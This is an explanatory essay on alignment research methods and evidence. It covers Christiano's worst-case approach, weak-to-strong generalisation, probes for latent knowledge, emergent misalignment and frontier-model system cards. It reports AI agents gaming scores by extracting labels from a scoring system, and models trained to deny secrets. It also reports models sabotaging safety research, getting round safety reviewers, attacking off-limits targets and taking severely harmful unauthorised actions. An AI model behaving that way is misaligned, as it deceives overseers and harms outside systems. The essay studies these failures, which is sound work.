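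Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained its success in the early 2000s with what they called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses a problem, and then every number in it changes by a small random amount. The analyst averages the running time over these random changes, and then considers the adversary's worst choice:

max over A of E[T(A + σG)].

Here A is the adversary's problem, G is random noise, σ is the size of the noise and T is the running time. If σ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary worst case. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex algorithm, its value grows only polynomially (like a fixed power, not like 2ⁿ) with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. The very slow cases depend on precise relationships between the numbers, which small measurement errors are enough to break.

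An alignment method might fail on a network that an adversary carefully constructed but succeed on nearly every network that training produces. The breaker would describe the constructed network, and the builder would drop a method that could have worked.

But users of the simplex algorithm could see whether a run had finished and could check the answer, so they had good reason to trust the algorithm long before anyone could explain why it worked. AI developers lack this advantage, because a failed alignment method may give no sign that it has failed. Noise also removes only failures that depend on a precise coincidence. The human simulator doesn't seem to depend on one, because it fits the training labels as long as nobody can label the cases it would get wrong. To get a result like Spielman and Teng's, alignment researchers would have to find some fact about training that rules out the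 bad networks and show that it still holds for much more capable models.

The history of linear programming also gives some support to worst-case thinking, because insisting on a worst-case guarantee eventually led to practical algorithms. Theorists knew that the simplex method was slow on some problems, and they wanted an algorithm that was fast on all of them. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time on every linear program, though in practice it was too slow to replace simplex. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 also had a worst-case guarantee, and its descendants now compete with simplex on large real problems. However, people could use simplex until these methods were developed, and alignment researchers may not have a method that works as well in the meantime.

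### Tidy models and messy ones

Christiano admits that a real network wouldn't learn the simple kinds of thinking in his failure stories, such as simulating physics at a low level or deducing everything from a list of axioms. He supposes that this makes many people doubt the stories are useful. But he doubts that a technique which fails on simple thinking will work on complicated thinking. He expects the thinking of powerful models to be complicated, but to include steps like those in his stories, such as logical deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics at some level of detail.

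He also argues that a bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts. If each of k parts has an independent 90% chance of being understandable, the chance that all of them are is 0.9ᵏ. That is 35% for ten parts and about 0.003% for a hundred, although with a hundred parts at least one is almost certain to be understandable. Safety usually requires understanding every part, because a single part that nobody understands could be the one that plans a deception.

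A technique might instead work on simple models and fail on complicated ones. Christiano thinks this is more plausible than the reverse, but it doesn't worry him, because his method can start with simple models and then move on to complicated ones.

Some methods fail on tidy cases but work on messy ones. The simplex algorithm fails on carefully arranged problems and succeeds on messy ones, and smoothed analysis shows that it succeeds because of the messiness. Christiano wrote in early 2021 that he hadn't seen an alignment scheme that used complexity in this way. The ELK report that he and his colleagues published later that year contains something close to one, a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker could defeat the penalty easily only if the predictor had a short description, so it looked promising for predictors as complicated as real ones appear to be. The penalty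 doesn't refute Christiano's general view, but a researcher who concentrated on tidy cases might give up on such a method too early.

### Whether any method can pass

Christiano called feasibility one of his biggest concerns about his own methodology. Many people he described it to thought the task was impossible, because they believed any algorithm would surely go badly wrong under some conditions. In 2021 he gave odds of 25 to 50% for finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, and he separately put the chance that the task was possible at all at about 50%. He said the second estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that it would be crazy to be confident on such a basis.

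One reason he gave was his own progress. Ten years earlier he would have given much lower odds, and at one stage he felt fairly hopeless. He later came to believe that people could use AI assistants to reach better judgements than they could alone, and then that imitative generalisation might fix the main remaining weakness of that idea. This account describes obstacles overcome, but it reflects one man's opinions, and he said himself that much of the progress was rediscovering things other people already knew.

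He also relied on theorists' record of either solving their problems or learning why they can't, though he acknowledged exceptions. Worst-case alignment could turn out to be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. He thought such cases were rare, and that even a problem that hard would be worth working on. But he remarked elsewhere in the post that academics tend to pick problems they think they can solve. If so, theorists' record comes from a favourable selection of problems, whereas alignment researchers didn't choose theirs for being easy.

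Christiano also drew hope from modern machine learning, which rests largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales. Perhaps alignment can rest on such algorithms too. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the observation that simple, general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Christiano thought this was great news for anyone looking for a really simple solution to alignment, though some people take it as bad news.

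One commenter gave a general reason to expect failure. Many alignment schemes use helper models to train or check stronger ones. If no possible model is both useful enough to help and weak or simple enough for people to check unaided, then any scheme that needs helpers must at some point trust one that may itself be egregiously misaligned. As an analogy, the commenter pointed to the animals that evolution produced between the first mammal and humans. The first mammal was simple enough to be safe but useless as a research assistant. Humans might be useful enough but wouldn't be safe, and it seems that no animal in between was both safe and useful enough.

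Evolution wasn't selecting for such an animal, as the commenter conceded, but AI developers don't know how to look for such a model either. If the story is plausible, it defeats a whole family of schemes, as Christiano hopes a good failure story will. It doesn't apply to schemes that need no helpers. It also assumes a gap between safe models and useful ones. Nobody has demonstrated that gap, and developers could search for models that fill it.

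### Bridges and insecure software

Christiano was also optimistic because egregious misalignment felt strange to him. He had a strong sense that people ought to be able to avoid it if they knew what they were doing, whatever the empirical facts. This led to the longest argument in the comments.

The first objector found egregious misalignment entirely natural, because almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A second objector feared that Christiano's wording would mislead newcomers. Someone at an AI company might read that the failure was strange and conclude that it could arise only if they added some unusual code. The objector argued that any training scheme people could currently write down in detail would produce the failure.

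Another participant compared AI systems to bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would collapse at once, but real bridges reliably stay up on the day they open. "Default" can therefore mean what happens in most possible designs or what happens in the designs that people actually build. Instrumental convergence concerns most possible designs. The participant thought that a critic who predicts that real AI systems will fail also needs to identify something specific that developers are likely to get wrong, just as someone predicting a bridge's collapse might point to a crack in a particular pillar.

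The second objector replied that the comparison works only if someone can sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet sketch the equivalent for AI. Another reader asked whether bridges hadn't collapsed quite often for thousands of years before builders had seen enough of them to develop exact models.

Christiano preferred a comparison with software. Unzipping a malicious file might make a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. This is an extreme and strange thing for an unzipping program to do, and he thought that programmers who write their code properly should be able to prevent it, however compression works. He agreed that without extensive precautions it is also, in a sense, the default. Engineers can rarely hope to rule out a failure in the worst case, but they have a chance when the failure is so clearly different from what they want. By contrast,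 if someone asked him whether a bridge could stay up even in the worst case, he would first ask why that should be possible.

One commenter found the software comparison helpful but thought it trivial to say that a failure seems preventable, since the same is true when someone pulls the pin from a grenade and sits on it. Christiano replied that he didn't think the claim was trivial for AI, unless prevention meant not running the AI. His intuition that people can prevent egregious misalignment didn't seem to depend on any empirical fact, so he found it plausible that the solution wouldn't either.

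The objectors were mainly concerned with what happens if developers take no special precautions, and Christiano with whether an adequate precaution exists. Both could be right, since a safeguard could rule out a failure that would otherwise be nearly certain. The worst-case programme depends only on Christiano's claim, but his comparison with software supports it less well than he suggests. A programmer writes every instruction in an unzipping program and can restrict what each one does. Nobody writes the instructions that a neural network learns, so its developers can't restrict them in the same way.

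### What cryptography's record suggests

Christiano feels that worst-case alignment is heading towards a precise problem, and he takes encouragement from cryptography, which early on moved from informal stories to exact definitions. One such definition, semantic security, requires roughly that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper work out anything about its contents.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the same analogy didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it did Dai. He linked to an account of security systems that had failed in practice, and asked whether Christiano would want alignment proofs like the security proofs in cryptography before letting an AI become potentially superintelligent. He also asked what should happen if such proofs weren't feasible, or if nobody could be confident that the proofs' definitions and assumptions were correct.

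Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if someone walked him through cases in which careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and systems fail because their owners have other priorities, seldom because nobody could have imagined the attack. He thought that even he, a layman in security with a theoretical background, could usually find a gap between a proof and the system it was meant to protect.

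He suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to remote computers, as a test case. There might be no important gap between SSH's security proof and real software. If there is one, people might already know about it, an interested layman might find it with moderate effort, or only an expert might find it, with a lot of effort. Christiano guessed that people already knew of a gap or that a layman could find one. Dai's pessimism would be best supported if only an expert could find it.

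In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered small pieces of text from SSH connections, although other researchers had published a security proof for the protocol's design some years before. The proof treated decrypting a message as a single step, but real software decrypted the message's length first and acted on it, which gave an attacker useful information. In hindsight the proof's simplification is obvious, and it is the sort that Christiano thinks a suspicious theorist would question. But experts took several years to publish the attack, and SSH is far simpler than a large neural network. The case gives Dai's worry more support than Christiano's guess would suggest.

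Christiano had another reason not to rely too heavily on the analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers defend a system against existing opponents, while alignment researchers mainly try to avoid creating one. He wasn't sure that the two problems behave alike. If alignment is easier, cryptography's failures are less discouraging, but its successes are also less relevant as a model.

Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want people to prove whatever properties they can, demonstrate how the system could fail if key claims were wrong, and measure how its behaviour changes with scale. He would also want developers to alter the training procedure in the most harmful ways that their safety argument still permits, train models under those conditions, and test them extensively.

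## Experiments on whether training carries over to harder cases

Researchers can build a small version of the vault problem with existing models. They need a supervisor who gets some cases wrong and an answer key withheld from both the supervisor and the model. After training, they compare the model's answers with the key to see whether the model learned the truth or the supervisor's mistakes.

### A weak model as the supervisor

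In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

They first fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) using correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and they fine-tuned the large model (the "student") on those labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as a ceiling, the best result they could expect from the student.

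In almost every setting, the student did better than its supervisor, even though it was trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels. The team called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Their explanation is that a large model has already learned most of what the task requires during its general training, so the labels only have to indicate which task the developers have in mind.

To measure the improvement they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

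PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 72%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
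|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, such as judging the sentiment of a review | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
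| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to alignment practice, since developers use it to train real assistants. It also had the worst results. The extra training raised its PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

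The table also shows how hard it is to choose a trend to extend. Larger students recovered more of the gap in the language tests but less of it in chess, so extending the trend from one would give the wrong prediction for the other. The team listed the difference between the language and reward-modelling results among the things they couldn't explain.

Their remedy for chess directly tests the step-by-step argument. They trained two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, each on labels from the one before, instead of using the smallest to train the largest directly. This helped considerably in chess, where small steps had already worked better than large ones. In early trials, it helped only slightly on the language tests and not at all in reward modelling.

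### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data and enough training, a student should fit its supervisor's labels exactly, which would bring the PGR down to 0. The team saw early signs of this when the gap between the models was wide. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On the language tests, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

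A better remedy was to change the loss to reward the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tests from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors.

More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even without this change. Burns and colleagues warned against concluding that the human simulator will become less of a problem as models grow. Their large models had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future systems will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Imitating a human supervisor may therefore be much easier for them.

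The team also worried that their tasks were too familiar. A model's web training data probably includes many similar questions with correct answers, but it won't include people demonstrating superhuman knowledge. To test this concern, they used a 2012 image classifier to label pictures for a much stronger network that had learned from images without labels. The stronger network still clearly outperformed the classifier. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on earlier exposure to correct answers, at least for recognising objects.

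A student with a high PGR can also make the errors that matter most. Suppose a student matches the 80% ceiling except on 1% of questions, where something has fooled the supervisor and the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answer. It scores 79%, so its PGR is 19/20 = 0.95. If that 1% contains every case in which someone has stolen the diamond, the student detects none of the thefts.

### Unfamiliar data and missing information

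In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data that it had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained the supervisor, an image classifier, on ordinary photographs and then had it label corrupted ones. They tested 19 kinds of corruption, and on 11 of them the student performed worse than its supervisor.

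Their remedy is to use several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much to rely on each. Training begins with the examples all the supervisors agree on, since those labels are more likely to be right. On unfamiliar data, this method beat the best alternatives by more than 30%. But it needs at least some supervisors to be right. If a trick fools all of them, the method would treat their unanimous wrong labels as the most trustworthy.

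Theorists have tried to explain why a student can outperform its supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assume that the student can represent more than the supervisor, that its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or that developers stop its training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. These explanations predict different results at larger scales. The paper also cites experiments in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives further reason for caution, with a proof that links the student's errors to the quality of its supervisor and to overfitting on the supervisor's labels.

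*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs a small example in which nobody could tell from unlabelled data whether a student would improve on its supervisor. Let u, z and v be three independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The table gives the average squared error of the supervisor and the student in two possible worlds.

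| The truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first world the supervisor is right about v and the student loses that knowledge, so training makes things worse. In the second the supervisor is wrong about v, and the student does better by ignoring it. The coin tosses, the supervisor's predictions and the student's predictions are identical in both worlds, so the developers cannot tell which world they are in, however much of this data they collect.

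Li and Cai show that a modest number of correct labels can supply the missing information. The number needed depends on how much remains unresolved between the supervisors, not on the size of the student. Their proofs cover only linear students, which are far simpler than a fine-tuned language model. Someone must also produce the correct labels, which is impossible for tampering that people cannot detect.

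A student might also behave differently on questions its supervisor understands than on questions the supervisor doesn't. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes experiments in which strong models behaved well where the weak supervisor was knowledgeable and worse where it wasn't. Training only on correct, confident labels didn't help, but going through an intermediate model helped somewhat. The researchers suggested that a strong model might infer what its supervisor knows from the examples it receives, but they had not established how.

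### Training with no supervisor at all

If labels from a weak supervisor cause the trouble, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model generate its own labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels D with a high

score(D) = α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

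where α sets the balance between the two terms. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. The hope is that labels which fit together this well reflect a single concept that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness.

On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. In another test, the model guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, and again matched the result with correct labels. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the assistant did as well as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

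This apparent reversal of the poor reward-modelling result of 2023 is uncertain, because another of Anthropic's reward models graded the assistants. The comparison would not reveal any fault that this grader also misses.

Wen and colleagues also built a test that their method was bound to fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and the algorithm did no better than chance, since nothing about the poems would lead a model to that rule. The method finds whatever concept stands out to the model, which may not be the one the developers want. A human simulator's answers would also be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so this score would not obviously favour the truth over what people would believe.

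### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the original problem to AI agents. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

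This nearly closed the gap on a task much like the one with the worst results in 2023. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were effectively using the test data in their search. Results on other data are therefore more informative. The team applied two of the agents' methods, unchanged, to mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the student's unaided guesses, which were much worse there.

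The team also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The idea had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the experiment on small models, but here it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspected that they had failed to draw out the model's knowledge, and said they had tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between replies.

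The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the maths data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points, for example, getting one more answer right raises the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label.

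None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team blocked some of them. The team could recognise the cheating because they had correct answers and could inspect the agents' work. Weak-to-strong research aims to find methods for tasks with no answer key, where nobody can check directly whether a winning method still works.

### Probes trained on Alice and tested on Bob

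Another approach is to look for the truth inside the model instead of relying on its answers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while processing a question. Developers can train a probe on cases they understand and hope that it still works on cases they don't. But on easy cases where the model answers correctly, a probe could learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say. This is the same ambiguity as between the two reporters in the vault example.

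In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated the two by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a model given Bob's name is trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

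They then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that tracks the truth should still give the right answers, while one that tracks the model's output should repeat Bob's mistakes.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels from Alice's cases scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

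So the models still represented the right answer internally when they gave the wrong one, and a probe could usually find it. ARC's worst-case work leaves open what training actually produces, and this result is encouraging. But it depended on the layer probed. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The team proposed a rule for picking an early enough layer partly because their results had shown where probes worked, which no one could have checked without the correct answers.

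The best method recovered about 92% of the gap on judging the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on science questions. Across the models compared, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% when the team created the quirk by changing all of a model's parameters instead of adding a small adjustment. More extensive training may therefore make the truth harder to find.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without finding the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged cases where the outputs looked unusual by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of about 0.95. The approach is promising, but it was tested on a simple quirk that the researchers had trained into the models. Nothing in that training rewarded hiding information from probes, and the right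 answers were facts that people already knew, such as sums and the locations of cities.

### Harder conditions for probes

Later studies have tested these methods under less favourable conditions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier datasets were too easy. In most of them, no feature stood out to the model more than truth, true and false statements were equally common, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested methods that use no labels, as well as probes trained on easy questions.

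In one dataset, politicians' statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, most of the methods picked up political leaning, which was more salient to the model. Another dataset mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether a method would be less confident about the opinions. A third contained sequences of computer commands. In training, 50%, 99% or all of these sequences were safe, since real developers will have few examples of the attacks they want to catch.

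No method performed reliably on any of these challenges. Combining several predictors, and mixing training on easy questions with methods that use no labels, only partly made up for the losses. Canavan and colleagues used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. Still, the failures came from ordinary features of real data and didn't require a hostile model.

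Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that deny what they know, which is closer to deception. They trained one model to write replies suited to a female user but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They then gave another AI system various tools to try to discover the secret. The most effective approach, which didn't involve looking inside the model, was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret.

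This shows that a model can fail to keep a secret even after being trained to deny it. But the result depends heavily on the training. These models had learned to deny the secret when asked directly, and the auditor got round this by not asking directly. Developers can't assume that the same approach would work on a model with a reason to hide something.

### From insecure code to broader misbehaviour

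The experiments so far test whether good training carries over to harder cases. Bad training can carry over too, and in one well-known case it generalised much more widely than researchers expected.

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, admiration for Nazis or dangerous advice, although the training data contained no such material. They called this emergent misalignment.

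The rate varied widely between models. The figures below are approximate and cover a small set of questions the team selected.

| Model after training on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Almost none |

On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was only about 6%, so the rates on the selected questions overstate how often the problem appears. Judging by the rates, more capable models may be more susceptible, but four models that also differ in design and earlier training are too little evidence for a trend.

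In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it also mattered what the code implied about the assistant writing it. In another experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when a particular signal appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the signal was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have missed the problem.

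Hardly anyone seems to have predicted the result. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who followed it up later in 2025, cited a pre-publication survey in which experts found it highly unexpected. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

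Researchers at OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". They also found that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. This is reassuring if developers know that something has gone wrong and their tests cover the situations in which it shows.

In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of the environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also became more generally misaligned, and even tried to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

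The same team largely prevented the wider misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer generalised from cheating to sabotage. So a sentence in the prompt could change how the model generalised, which supports Christiano's observation that methods often depend on detailed facts about what networks learn.

Emergent misalignment is a problem for both stances. A researcher who extrapolated from earlier fine-tuning would have expected the model to write bad code but otherwise behave normally. A breaker could have proposed a failure story like this, but apparently few people had thought of it, and the worst-case test covers only the stories that somebody thinks of. It is the sort of "unknown unknown" that Christiano hoped experiments would uncover. Some researchers also find it hopeful, because a model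 that can generalise from insecure code to being a bad assistant might also generalise from a moderate number of good examples to being a good one.

### When the model knows about the answer key

A single experiment is enough to show that a kind of generalisation can happen. The weak-to-strong results show that a student does not have to copy its supervisor, and the quirky models show that a model can give false answers while still representing the true ones. The insecure-code experiments show an unfavourable kind of generalisation, in which narrow training causes broad misalignment, so a breaker no longer has to argue that this is plausible.

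It is much harder to show that a favourable result will persist. Every experiment described here needs an answer key. A model that told the truth only when it believed somebody could check might therefore reach a PGR of 1, and researchers could not tell from that result how it behaves when no key exists.

The small students in these experiments almost certainly didn't reason in this way, so the results are trustworthy measurements of those students. But the experiments therefore leave out the ability that could make a future model behave differently. Repeating them on larger models tests the second premise of the extrapolative argument, that the pattern persists with scale, but not the third, that the model isn't reacting to the test itself.

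Experimenters could ask questions that look uncheckable but whose answers they know. True answers to these questions would be better evidence than good performance on a standard benchmark. But the test only works if the model does not detect that its answers can be checked, which becomes harder to ensure as models get better at recognising tests.

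## What successive frontier models have shown

AI companies test each new frontier model before releasing it and publish many of the results in a system card. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that the next models would misbehave less can check that prediction against these results. The companies' own figures mostly support it, but they have become harder to trust.

### Misbehaviour that became rarer

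When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it reported that the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as Opus 4.5's, though some kinds had increased. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, and reported a similar improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models more directly, because the company ran GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests.

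| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way past a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted, off-limits target when the assigned task is nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions about when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
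| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, replayed each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue from there. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the two models misbehaved equally often, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, however.

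OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. It didn't build training tasks to match the third test either, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's good behaviour therefore seems to have carried over to situations outside its training.

Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic's study of "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic ran each model five times on twelve simulated scenarios and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic hadn't been measuring biased reasoning across its training runs, so it can't have produced the improvement by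 training against this score.

### Automating the repairs

Developers may also be getting faster at fixing the failures they know about. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten such failures to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, checked the score and tried again.

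On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The team combined the benchmark results for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

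Most of the target models had only two to seven billion parameters. But in one early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The unfinished model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a small example of the process described in the step-by-step argument, in which one model helps to align a stronger one.

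Chen and colleagues don't know whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model hoping for a lucky score. The agents can only work on failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### Tests that disagree

Scores from different system cards often can't be compared directly. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Between Sol and Astra, it increased the number of misalignment categories it tracked from six to eleven, and it revised some of its alignment tests again less than three weeks after Astra's release. Comparing companies is harder still because, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, laboratories often test different things and may use different versions or settings of the same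 benchmark.

Rerunning old models on new tests avoids this problem, but developers often build those tests from failures they have just seen, which makes the older model look worse than it is. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 tasks, and their failures are independent. On a test made from the older model's 100 failures, the older model fails every task and the newer one fails about 10%. Some of OpenAI's tests may exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol in this way, though the replayed coding tasks shouldn't, because OpenAI didn't select them for Sol's failures.

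An outside test showed the opposite trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a later comparison in which a pre-release Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

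OpenAI's test with the planted target also measured whether a model attacks something off-limits during a difficult cybersecurity task. Astra's rate was zero and Sol's was above 50%. A researcher who extended the trend from one of these tests would wrongly predict the result of the other.

### A model that broke the trend

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than nearly all earlier Claude models. During 2026, test agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions against real outside systems. Anthropic then simulated the conditions of its own cases and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful.

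| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as the model Anthropic compared it with. Anthropic said its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

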